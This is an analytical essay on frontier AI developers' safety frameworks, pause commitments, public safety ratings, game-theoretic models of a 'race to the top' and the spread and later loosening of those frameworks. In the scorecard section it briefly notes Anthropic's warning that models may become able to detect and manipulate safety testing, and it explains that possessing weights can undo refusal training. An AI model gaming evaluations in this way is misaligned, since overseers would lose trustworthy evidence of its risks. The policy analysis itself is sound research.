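# Competing on safety: the race to the top and public ratings of AI developers

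## What frontier developers promise about safety, and who grades them

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The earliest, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), put the scale of catastrophe at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and no outside body was responsible for checking them. Since 2024 a few organisations have taken on that job by publishing grades. The best known are the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, and the ratings of SaferAI, a French nonprofit. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*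 that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, thought ratings might press companies to improve their internal processes. Campos meant them as a stopgap until governments made their own assessments.

### Who the developers are, and what caution costs them

The Index covers nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are American or American-owned, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. The term "frontier developer" is loose. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, "frontier AI" meant general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). Applied strictly, that definition would exclude any company a few months behind the leaders, but most people use the word more broadly.

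Testing a model for dangerous abilities, building filters against misuse and securing the computers that hold it can all delay a launch, and a rival that skips this work may reach customers first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic arguably had the chance to launch just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic was unsure that it wanted to start a race and released later, which he thought had "real commercial consequences". On November 30, 2026, he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of building one, by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to work that includes alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier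 Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

When competition punishes this sort of restraint, the result is a race to the bottom, in which companies gain by weakening their safeguards or lose by keeping them, and standards drift towards those of the least careful firm. A footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy contains an example of how this could happen. If a company judges the danger of its model by comparison with what the public can already get, one careless release by a rival raises the baseline, and every other company can then describe an equally dangerous model as adding no risk. Anthropic ruled this out for itself and said it would compare its models with search engines and textbooks, but not with other companies' language models.

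In a race to the top, the reverse of a race to the bottom, firms gain by matching or beating each other's safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an example from hiring. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim, and he grants in the same passage that the race to the bottom is "very real". He also warns that "race to the top" is commonly misread as hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

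### How an if-then commitment works

Most safety frameworks rest on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. The paper's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction.

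The "if" is a capability threshold, or tripwire. In the example, a model crosses it when it can advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. Both safeguards are needed because anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, that means stopping development at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the threshold.

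The commitment appeals partly because people can accept it even if they disagree about when, or whether, the dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year gets real protection, and someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing.

Testing is difficult because nobody can responsibly run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a model, money and basic equipment and see whether they could build the weapon. Developers therefore use substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless stand-in or, far more often, written questions about biology and chemistry. These are easier than the real task by design, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that a model is close.

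Anthropic ran into this problem. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were too weak to show that the risk was high. In the post introducing the third version of its policy, the company called this a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but those results were ambiguous too, and such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they end. In unclear cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But when no test can settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, the company that made the promise also decides whether it applies.

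### Promises to pause

The last part of the structure is the pause commitment, which sets out what happens when safeguards are late. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling, meaning any broad increase in its models' capabilities, or to delay new releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Without it, a framework is a list of safeguards the company would like to have by some date, and the company can keep scaling and releasing models if they are late.

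Pausing release and pausing development are different promises. A company that withholds a finished model from the public still has it, so thieves could steal it or staff could misuse it. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release if a model reaches its "High" threshold, and during development if it reaches the "Critical" one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine had set conditions for halting release and eight for halting development. Six had done both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had done neither.

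Press accounts of Anthropic's latest announcement differ on this point. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training, as Rojas does, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. The difference affects what the company has given up, because delaying training postpones the existence of a more powerful model, while pausing release only limits who can use one.

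Developers have also weakened their commitments to pause. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and some of its promises to delay now depend on other companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a commitment to delay if the company is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. A competitor clause is a provision that lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pause pledges too.

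Some safety promises are now legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Each developer must describe its thresholds but may define them itself.

### What a scorecard can grade

A scorecard is a public comparison that grades or ranks developers or models on safety. For the July 2026 Index, seven outside experts gave each company letter grades in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators. SaferAI's first ratings gave each of six companies a score out of five.

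Graders get much of their information from the companies. Besides frameworks, which contain promises about models that may not exist yet, the companies publish system cards (also called model cards), each reporting the capabilities, tests and safeguards of an existing model. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised a card for every significant new model and cited the one for Claude 2, its model at the time, as the current example. It now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover its models and activities together.

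Graders can look at what a company writes, what it does, or how its models behave in tests. Written policy is the easiest to grade, since anyone can read it and check it against a list. Conduct is much harder to grade because outsiders rarely see whether a company held back a model, overruled its safety staff or punished someone who complained. The Future of Life Institute therefore sends companies a survey about topics such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. Testing models directly lets a grader give every model the same tasks without relying on what the company says. But a test covers only what its designers thought of, and Anthropic warns that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

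A company's published safety policies can differ from its conduct and test results. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its written whistleblowing policy but says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Alibaba Cloud has no published framework, yet its models did better than expected on safety benchmarks. Grading on documents alone would have overrated Meta and perhaps underrated Alibaba Cloud.

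Different sorts of grades are also easy to confuse. Time magazine had to correct Chow's report on the first SaferAI ratings because it misstated how SaferAI graded the companies. SaferAI had assessed the companies' procedures for red teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws), but had not attacked any models itself. The Index can cause similar confusion because its reviewers consider documents, survey answers, reports of conduct and benchmark results together. This gives a fuller picture than any one of them, but readers can't tell from the letter grade alone whether it rose because the company wrote something, did something or released a model that scored better.

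This matters because of safety-washing, which means gaining a reputation for safety without a matching reduction in risk. For example, a company could publish a framework and get a better grade for it, but keep making release decisions as it did before. The Index's reviewers come close to alleging something similar when they write that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, meaning that leaders' reassuring statements do not fit the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. That mismatch is a reason to distrust the statements, but fully proving safety-washing would also require measuring how much risk the companies had removed, and there is no good way to do that yet.

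### From the first framework to the fourth Index

The main events fit into less than three years.

- September 2023: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, announced in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They pledged to publish frameworks by early 2025 and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Ten of the sixteen appear on METR's list of December 2025. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai, do not, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still advising both to publish a full framework.
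- October 2024: SaferAI released its first ratings.
- December 2024: The Future of Life Institute released the first AI Safety Index, on six companies. (The Institute's own list of past editions has November.)
- July 2026: The fourth edition of the Index appeared, after two in 2025, with evidence up to June 3.

xAI's case shows how hard it is to tell whether scorecards change what developers do or mainly how they appear. SaferAI gave the company zero in October 2024 because, Campos told Chow, it had published barely anything about risk management. He hoped it would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could update the grade. By December 2025 xAI had a framework, which according to METR included a condition for halting release. The grade may have contributed, but xAI had already promised a framework at Seoul, months before anyone rated it. And when the Future of Life Institute's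 reviewers examined the company in 2026, they found no procedure that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

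## Why competition might raise safety standards, and when it would not

The fourth of Anthropic's seven official values, listed in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, is to "ignite a race to the top on safety", so that developers have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems. The company adds that building such systems is a collective responsibility, "and the market agrees". Much of the argument depends on that last claim, because rivals who don't share Anthropic's worries would still have a reason to build safe systems if customers, employees or governments penalized carelessness.

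### How a careful company is supposed to pull its rivals along

Amodei explained the idea in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said he wants to move the industry to a better equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone, and that "the point isn't to be virtuous." He connected this with his departure from OpenAI. He thinks arguing with a company's leaders about their vision is unproductive, and that it works better to found another company and do things differently. If that company does well, he expects competitors to copy whatever seems to be working.

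Amodei's main example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic assigned one of its early teams to it and published the results, although the work had no commercial use for three or four years. Other companies then started their own teams. Amodei said that some were inspired and others feared looking worse than a competitor, since "no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor". Recruits added to the pressure by explaining their choice to the companies they had turned down.

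*Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, also discusses customers and regulators. One founder reports that customers often say they are choosing Claude because they know it is safer. They don't want a model that makes things up or is easy to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards). Anthropic sells safety, so it has some reason to remember such comments. Another founder describes explaining the Responsible Scaling Policy to US senators, who thought it completely normal to guard a model against theft and misuse and were surprised that not everyone did. Once legislators regard a precaution as normal, a company without it has to explain why. The founders compare this to car safety, saying "we'll build seat belts and everyone else can copy them".

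A race to the top works only if the careful company also succeeds. If prioritising safety ruined a company, its rivals would conclude that it would ruin them too. One founder criticises the idea that it is virtuous to "nobly fail", because people who care about safety would then lose their influence to people who don't.

Once rivals have copied a practice, it no longer sets the first company apart, and Amodei says Anthropic then has to find a new one to keep the race going. His example is constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. He saw the rules OpenAI later published for its models as a similar idea, and thought Anthropic could borrow from them.

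### The separate case for being at the frontier

People often confuse this argument with the one for why a careful company should build frontier models at all. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the version in Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, which holds that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, separates the two arguments within the company's founding thesis and thinks the one for building frontier models is doing better than the race to the top.

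Either claim could be true without the other. A careful company at the frontier might do some good even if nobody copied it, since it would at least handle its own models well and could study dangers that appear only in strong ones. The co-founders say they scaled up language models at OpenAI partly because the models of the time were too weak for a safety technique that trains a model on people's feedback. Existing companies could also start competing on safety without a new entrant if their customers demanded it.

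The frontier claim also assumes that powerful AI would arrive about as soon without the careful company. The race to the top doesn't depend on that assumption. But like the frontier claim, it has required Anthropic to build models good enough to compete with the best, because a company can't show that care is compatible with success unless it succeeds.

### A two-firm illustration

Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether the pull is strong enough, but invented numbers can show how the parts of the argument fit together. Suppose two firms, A and B, share a market worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or careless.

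- If both choose the same, they get 50 each.
- Care costs 10, for testing, filters and so on.
- A careful firm loses 15 of its share to a careless rival, which gets to market sooner.
- Each careless firm costs both firms 8 in expected accidents, because one firm's accident damages the whole industry.
- A visible lead in safety moves 40q of share to the careful firm. Here q measures how well buyers can see safety, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

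A careful firm with a careless rival starts with 50, loses 15, wins 40q, pays 10 for care and loses 8 to the rival's accidents, which leaves it 17 + 40q. The careless rival gets 57 − 40q. Each firm gets 40 if both are careful and 50 − 16 = 34 if both are careless.

A firm that switches from careless to careful loses 25 (10 in costs and 15 in share) and gains 40q + 8. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if 40q + 8 > 25, which means q > 0.425. With these numbers, the threshold is the same whatever the other firm does.

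At q = 0.2, buyers see little. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 40, 40 | 25, 49 |
| A careless | 49, 25 | 34, 34 |

A does better by being careless, whether B is careful (49 rather than 40) or careless (34 rather than 25). The same is true for B, so both are careless and get 34, when they could each have had 40 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a simple model of the race to the bottom.

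At q = 0.6, care pays:

| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 40, 40 | 41, 33 |
| A careless | 33, 41 | 34, 34 |

Suppose both firms start careless, at 34 each. A becomes careful and rises to 41, while B falls to 33. B then copies A, which leaves both at 40. A has lost its advantage over B, much as Amodei describes, but it is still better off than when it started.

The value of speed and the law could also change the outcome. If speed became more valuable, so that a careless firm took 30 of share from a careful one instead of 15, the threshold would rise to q = 0.8. If it took more than 38, care would not be the better choice for a firm even with perfectly informed buyers. But if the law made a careless firm bear more than 25 of expected costs from its own accidents, care would be the better choice even if buyers saw nothing. The accident figure of 8 covers only the firms'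 own losses. In a real catastrophe most of the harm would fall on other people, so an outcome that suits both firms might still be terrible for the public.

### When a firm can fake care

The tables assume that buyers see how careful each firm really is. Suppose instead that a careless firm can spend 3 on looking careful, and that buyers can't tell the difference. At q = 0.6, a faker facing a careful rival gets 50 + 15 − 3 − 8 = 54, whereas real care would have earned it 40. The honest rival drops to 17 because buyers can no longer see that it is safer. It would do better to fake as well, and then both firms get 31, which is less than the 34 they would get if both were openly careless. Accidents are as likely as they would be if both were openly careless, but the public is misled about the risk.

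So a rating that everyone reads rewards faking if it can't detect fakes. Suppose it exposes a faker with probability d, and buyers then treat that firm like any other careless one. Against a careful rival, the faker can expect 54 − 40qd, so real care does better than faking only if q × d is more than 0.35. At q = 0.6, the rating has to catch more than 58 per cent of fakers. If buyers pay less attention, it has to catch more, because a faker loses less when exposed. At q = 0.45, just above the level at which care becomes worthwhile, the figure is about 78 per cent.

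Amodei partly answered this on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that he wants rivals to copy practices that are appealing "in substance, not just an appearance", and that researchers are sophisticated enough to look at the substance. That is plausible for researchers choosing between jobs, who may have friends at both companies, but less so for most customers. A grader who works mainly from published documents may not judge substance much better than customers do, as the case of Meta's whistleblowing policy suggests.

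### What the published models add

The best-known formal model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), is more pessimistic. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

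Suppose all teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore holds back as long as s is no more than D/e, so the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is D/e (or 1, if D/e is larger). With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity raises the winner's safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

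In *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams can increase the danger, and so can information about rivals' capability. Teams that know they are in a close race cut their safety, and the model has no customers to reward anyone for being safe. More information helps in the two-firm illustration, where q concerns only safety. Public comparisons of AI models often report both capability and safety, so they could make buyers more careful while also showing developers how little time they have to spare.

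*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the problem as one of collective action, in which each company may fail to take care even though all would gain if everyone did. It sets out five conditions that make cooperation more likely, most of which have a counterpart in the illustration. The conditions are that companies trust one another to cooperate, that they gain when everyone cooperates (40 each, not 34), that they suffer when nobody does (the shared accident costs), that a company loses little by cooperating alone, and that a company gains little by cheating. A public rating could help with trust, since a company is more willing to take precautions if it can check that others are taking them. It could also reduce the gain from cheating if it detects the cheating.

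Later models take more account of timing and differences between competitors. Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, studied a population of developers who tend to imitate the most successful strategy. When a decisive victory is close, unsafe developers can become dominant even though everyone would be better off if all were safe. The race to the top also depends on imitation, but the strategy that wins, and so gets copied, may not be safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that a large enough subsidy to one competitor could make the probability of disaster arbitrarily small. This is consistent with the result in *Racing to the Precipice* that a developer far ahead has room to be careful. It gives some support to wanting a careful company in front, but only if the company uses its lead to improve safety.

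### Pressure on some companies does not bind them all

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, advised "Don't rely on a 'race to the top'" in an April 2025 post in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. He accepts that competition can improve safety. When a model behaves in an untrustworthy way, customers complain, and once one company has fixed the problem, its competitors have to hurry to do the same. His objection, which he calls the adoption problem, is that every relevant developer has to adopt practices that are safe enough, and competition does not ensure this. Some companies copied Anthropic's framework within months, but Meta took 17.

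How much partial adoption helps depends on the kind of harm. A company that improves its model's medical advice protects its own users, so partial adoption does a proportionate amount of good. But one careless developer may be enough to give someone a model that can help make a biological weapon. Suppose competition makes each of nine developers, the number the AI Safety Index covers, 90 per cent likely to adopt a safeguard. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all nine adopt it is only about 39 per cent.

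A customer can tell when a model invents a legal case, but has little way of knowing whether the developer protects its model from theft. The customer may not care much either, since the victims of a theft would mostly be other people. So q could easily be high for reliability and close to zero for the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address.

Amodei largely agrees with Adler. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that, for some dangers, it does not matter that three out of five companies are safe if the other two are not. He also did not think the public could trust companies to keep to voluntary plans without oversight, and he wanted a uniform standard that everyone had to follow. The race to the top was one part of his answer, together with safety frameworks and narrowly targeted regulation.

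Competition may still help bring about such regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's policy, has found that governments are much more willing to require what developers already do than what no one has tried. On this view, careful companies test a practice and show that it is practical, and governments then require it of the rest. This is a good reply to Adler, but it works best for safeguards that place little burden on developers. Karnofsky observes that policymakers care enormously about not slowing the industry down, and he does not think governments have come close to requiring a pause.

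### Whether a careful entrant speeds up the race

A harsher criticism is that Anthropic has helped to create the danger it wants to reduce. To influence its rivals it has to compete with them, which means raising money, hiring scarce researchers and releasing models that those rivals must then try to beat. Critics add that its founders were already speeding up AI development before they left OpenAI. Amodei acknowledges that he and his collaborators "ran really hard" with the early work on language models, through GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Building Anthropic*, one co-founder remembers being reluctant to leave OpenAI, being unsure whether more AI developers would be good for the world, and arguing for a nonprofit that would do only safety research.

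The usual reply is that powerful AI was coming anyway. Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model gives this some support. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months and was partly due to doubts about the model's safety. But OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began without Anthropic. Critics can point out, however, that Google had invented the transformer, the design these models depend on, and did not fully commit to chatbots until ChatGPT appeared. If so, a few people's choices had considerable influence on the timing, and the defence is weaker for Anthropic because some of those people went on to found it.

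The pressure to keep up has not eased since. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public in the United States. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. If that reading is right, Anthropic now has a strong commercial reason to accelerate the most dangerous part of AI development.

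In the two-firm illustration, the entrant's safety record raises q by giving buyers something to compare, and its competition raises the 15 by making speed more valuable. If the 15 rises to 30, q has to reach 0.8 before anyone gains from care. Nobody can rerun the years since 2021 without Anthropic to find out which effect was larger. The critics have a strong case about the founders' role before 2021. It is harder to establish how much speed one more competitor added after ChatGPT, when several much richer companies were already racing.

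### Rivals that would welcome a pause

Karnofsky rejects the idea that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a leader's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In a prisoner's dilemma, a careless firm also gains from a careful rival (49 against 40 at q = 0.2), but it would still like a deal in which both are careful. Suppose that B does not believe in the accidents and counts their cost as zero. B then expects 50 if both firms are careless and 40 if both are careful, so it has no reason to want an agreement, even one that A would certainly keep.

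Buyers could still get such a firm to be careful, but they would have to see more. If B has no fear of accidents, it chooses care only if 40q > 25, so q must exceed 0.625. At q = 0.6, a sceptical firm remains careless even though one that believes in the risk would choose care.

Karnofsky names no companies, so outsiders cannot check his claim, and he is an Anthropic employee defending a change that made the company's promises less strict. His position is still compatible with a more modest race to the top. He expects companies to compete on measures that require less sacrifice than a pause, though he does not expect any one company to pause significantly by choice. If Anthropic publishes good Risk Reports, for example, readers can compare other companies' reports with them, and companies with poor reports will come under some pressure.

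Whether rivals copy a safeguard may therefore depend on its cost. In the illustration at q = 0.6, a firm that believes in the accidents will copy a safeguard only if it costs 17 or less. Anthropic found a similar divide in its own policy. It could manage the safeguards it introduced in 2025, mainly to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, but the stronger ones it had planned for later models might be impossible for any company acting alone. As an example, it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state-level attackers as "currently not possible".

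A company whose example leads others to raise their safety standards may also lead them to lower those standards if it publicly admits its own limits. Williams and Freund thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to leave in place promises it would not honour, but they worried that other companies would use the revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

A pause is among the most expensive safety measures a developer can take. Mowshowitz took the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would not slow its frontier work on its own, except by admitting outside evaluators, and that any further measures would have to apply across the industry. A month later the company announced a delay to pretraining, which went further than his reading suggested but was much less than the open-ended pause it promised in 2023. The delay is also a small test of Karnofsky's view, since Anthropic's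 competitors now have to decide whether to follow or to use the time to catch up.

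## How safety frameworks spread between companies and were later loosened

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of frontier developers copying one another. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says both companies adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, though Google DeepMind took eight. METR's first comparison of the frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. By December 2025 there were twelve. Meta published its framework in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic, and the other eight came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

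The later companies copied some parts of the idea more closely than others. METR found that all twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Only nine contained capability thresholds, and only seven included a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without such a plan, a dangerous model can look harmless. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but it sets no threshold for the catastrophic harms that Anthropic's policy was about.

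Some companies that promised a framework never produced one. METR counts twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments, including four that joined after the summit. Only twelve frameworks existed in December, so at least eight signatories had missed the early-2025 deadline and still had not published one. The original signatories missing from METR's list are Mistral, Z.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. All of them had pledged to publish a framework, though some may have felt that they had no frontier model to write about.

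### How much of this was rivalry

OpenAI published its safety framework five months before the Seoul summit, so the pledge made there cannot have been its reason. Google DeepMind published a few days before the summit opened, so it could have been responding to its rivals, the summit, or both. Meta published 17 months after Anthropic, just as the Seoul deadline arrived, which is hard to explain if its motive was fear of looking worse than Anthropic. Of the nine companies that followed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, seven had signed the Seoul pledge.

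METR introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023, and Karnofsky worked with METR that year to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. Anthropic was the first to try it. OpenAI's framework might therefore resemble Anthropic's because OpenAI copied it, or because the same people had been talking to both companies.

Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced two documents, a Capability Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. Six months later, The Decoder reported that OpenAI would add Safeguards Reports to the Capabilities Reports it already had. The matching name supports Williams and Freund's claim, since it suggests that OpenAI's staff had read Anthropic's policy closely. But it doesn't show that they feared losing customers or recruits to Anthropic, and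 a race to the top depends on that fear.

Staff pressure is harder to date. Karnofsky believes that these policies work mainly in companies where some employees take them seriously, and that outside pressure can at best lead other companies to hire such people. California's law, Senate Bill 53, passed in September 2025, after Meta and most of the others had published their frameworks. But companies could see regulation coming well before that, and a firm that expects to need a framework anyway loses little by writing one early.

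Most likely, rivalry and METR's advocacy together moved OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt safety frameworks, while the Seoul deadline did more to move the other companies. If so, Anthropic's example most influenced its two closest competitors, and governments had to extend it to others. At least eight companies that signed the Seoul pledge still did not follow through on it.

### Filters against biological weapons

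Copying a safeguard should reduce risk more directly than copying a document. Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The third, ASL-3, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic developed better classifiers, which are AI models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content.

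In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to vet some customers and relax the filters for them, screen conversations in real time, run slower and more detailed checks afterwards, and respond quickly to new ways around the protections. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Much of the difficulty was organisational, because teams across the company had to build the filters into live products, keep their costs down, and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Anthropic had declared the goal publicly, so busy departments could not easily treat the work as a low priority. Karnofsky still isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

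Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. It doesn't name them, so outsiders cannot check who copied whom. The companies may simply have been responding to the same danger. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that deep research, its AI research assistant, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats when tested without safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires protections before release once a model reaches that point, so OpenAI had reason to install a filter regardless of what Anthropic did. But if OpenAI had partly copied that framework from Anthropic, Anthropic could still have influenced the product through it, a year or more later.

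### From company policy to law

Anthropic says the principles behind these voluntary policies informed New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as well as California's SB 53. The two state laws require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The Code, a detailed guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, asks developers to do the same, but signing it is voluntary.

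California's SB 53 leaves more to the company than the European Code does. Under SB 53, a developer describes whatever thresholds it uses. Signatories to the Code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so a company has to decide what would make a model more dangerous than its present one before building such a model. Anthropic had once made a similar voluntary promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025 because, it said, dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels.

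Williams and Freund add that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and that the Code has a comparable report. Large developers have responded with separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May and kept its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

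The best result of the race to the top is that a practice one company tried in 2023 is now a legal duty for competitors that would never have copied it. But lawmakers mostly required developers to write a framework, publish it and report on it, and let them decide most of the contents. A company that puts its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document can presumably weaken them without changing the framework that the law requires it to follow.

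### Competitor clauses

Under a conditional promise to pause, a careful company might stop while a careless one continues. METR recognized this problem in 2023 and advised companies to keep the option of continuing if other developers' work made stopping dangerous, as long as they told their staff, their boards and the authorities that their own scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic's first policy contained only a narrow exception. According to Williams and Freund, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help defend against it. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.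 It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Other companies soon added clauses that linked their safeguards to what competitors did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. In April OpenAI reserved the right, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), to change its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted this clause, which drew criticism. The Decoder reported that any such change must not raise the overall level of risk.

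That condition may be weakest when OpenAI would need it. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, OpenAI could argue, perhaps correctly, that releasing an equally dangerous one would leave overall risk about the same. Anthropic's 2023 footnote was meant to avoid this problem.

A framework's definition of danger can also make it depend on what rivals do. Meta bases its thresholds on how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another company's model already enables that scenario, Meta's model is arguably no longer unique, so the wording could work like a competitor clause even though it mentions no competitor. According to METR's excerpts, OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this for biological weapons by using baselines that a rival's careless release cannot change. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline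 without generative AI.

By the spring of 2025, at least three leading developers had said in their frameworks that their safeguards might depend on what other companies did. They may have copied the clause from one another, but they also faced the same problem and had METR's advice about it. The loosening was well under way before Anthropic's much more noticeable revision in 2026.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

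Anthropic had been adjusting its policy all along. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 standard, it narrowed the standard's security requirements to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that a few employees who could steal a model made little difference to the risks in question.

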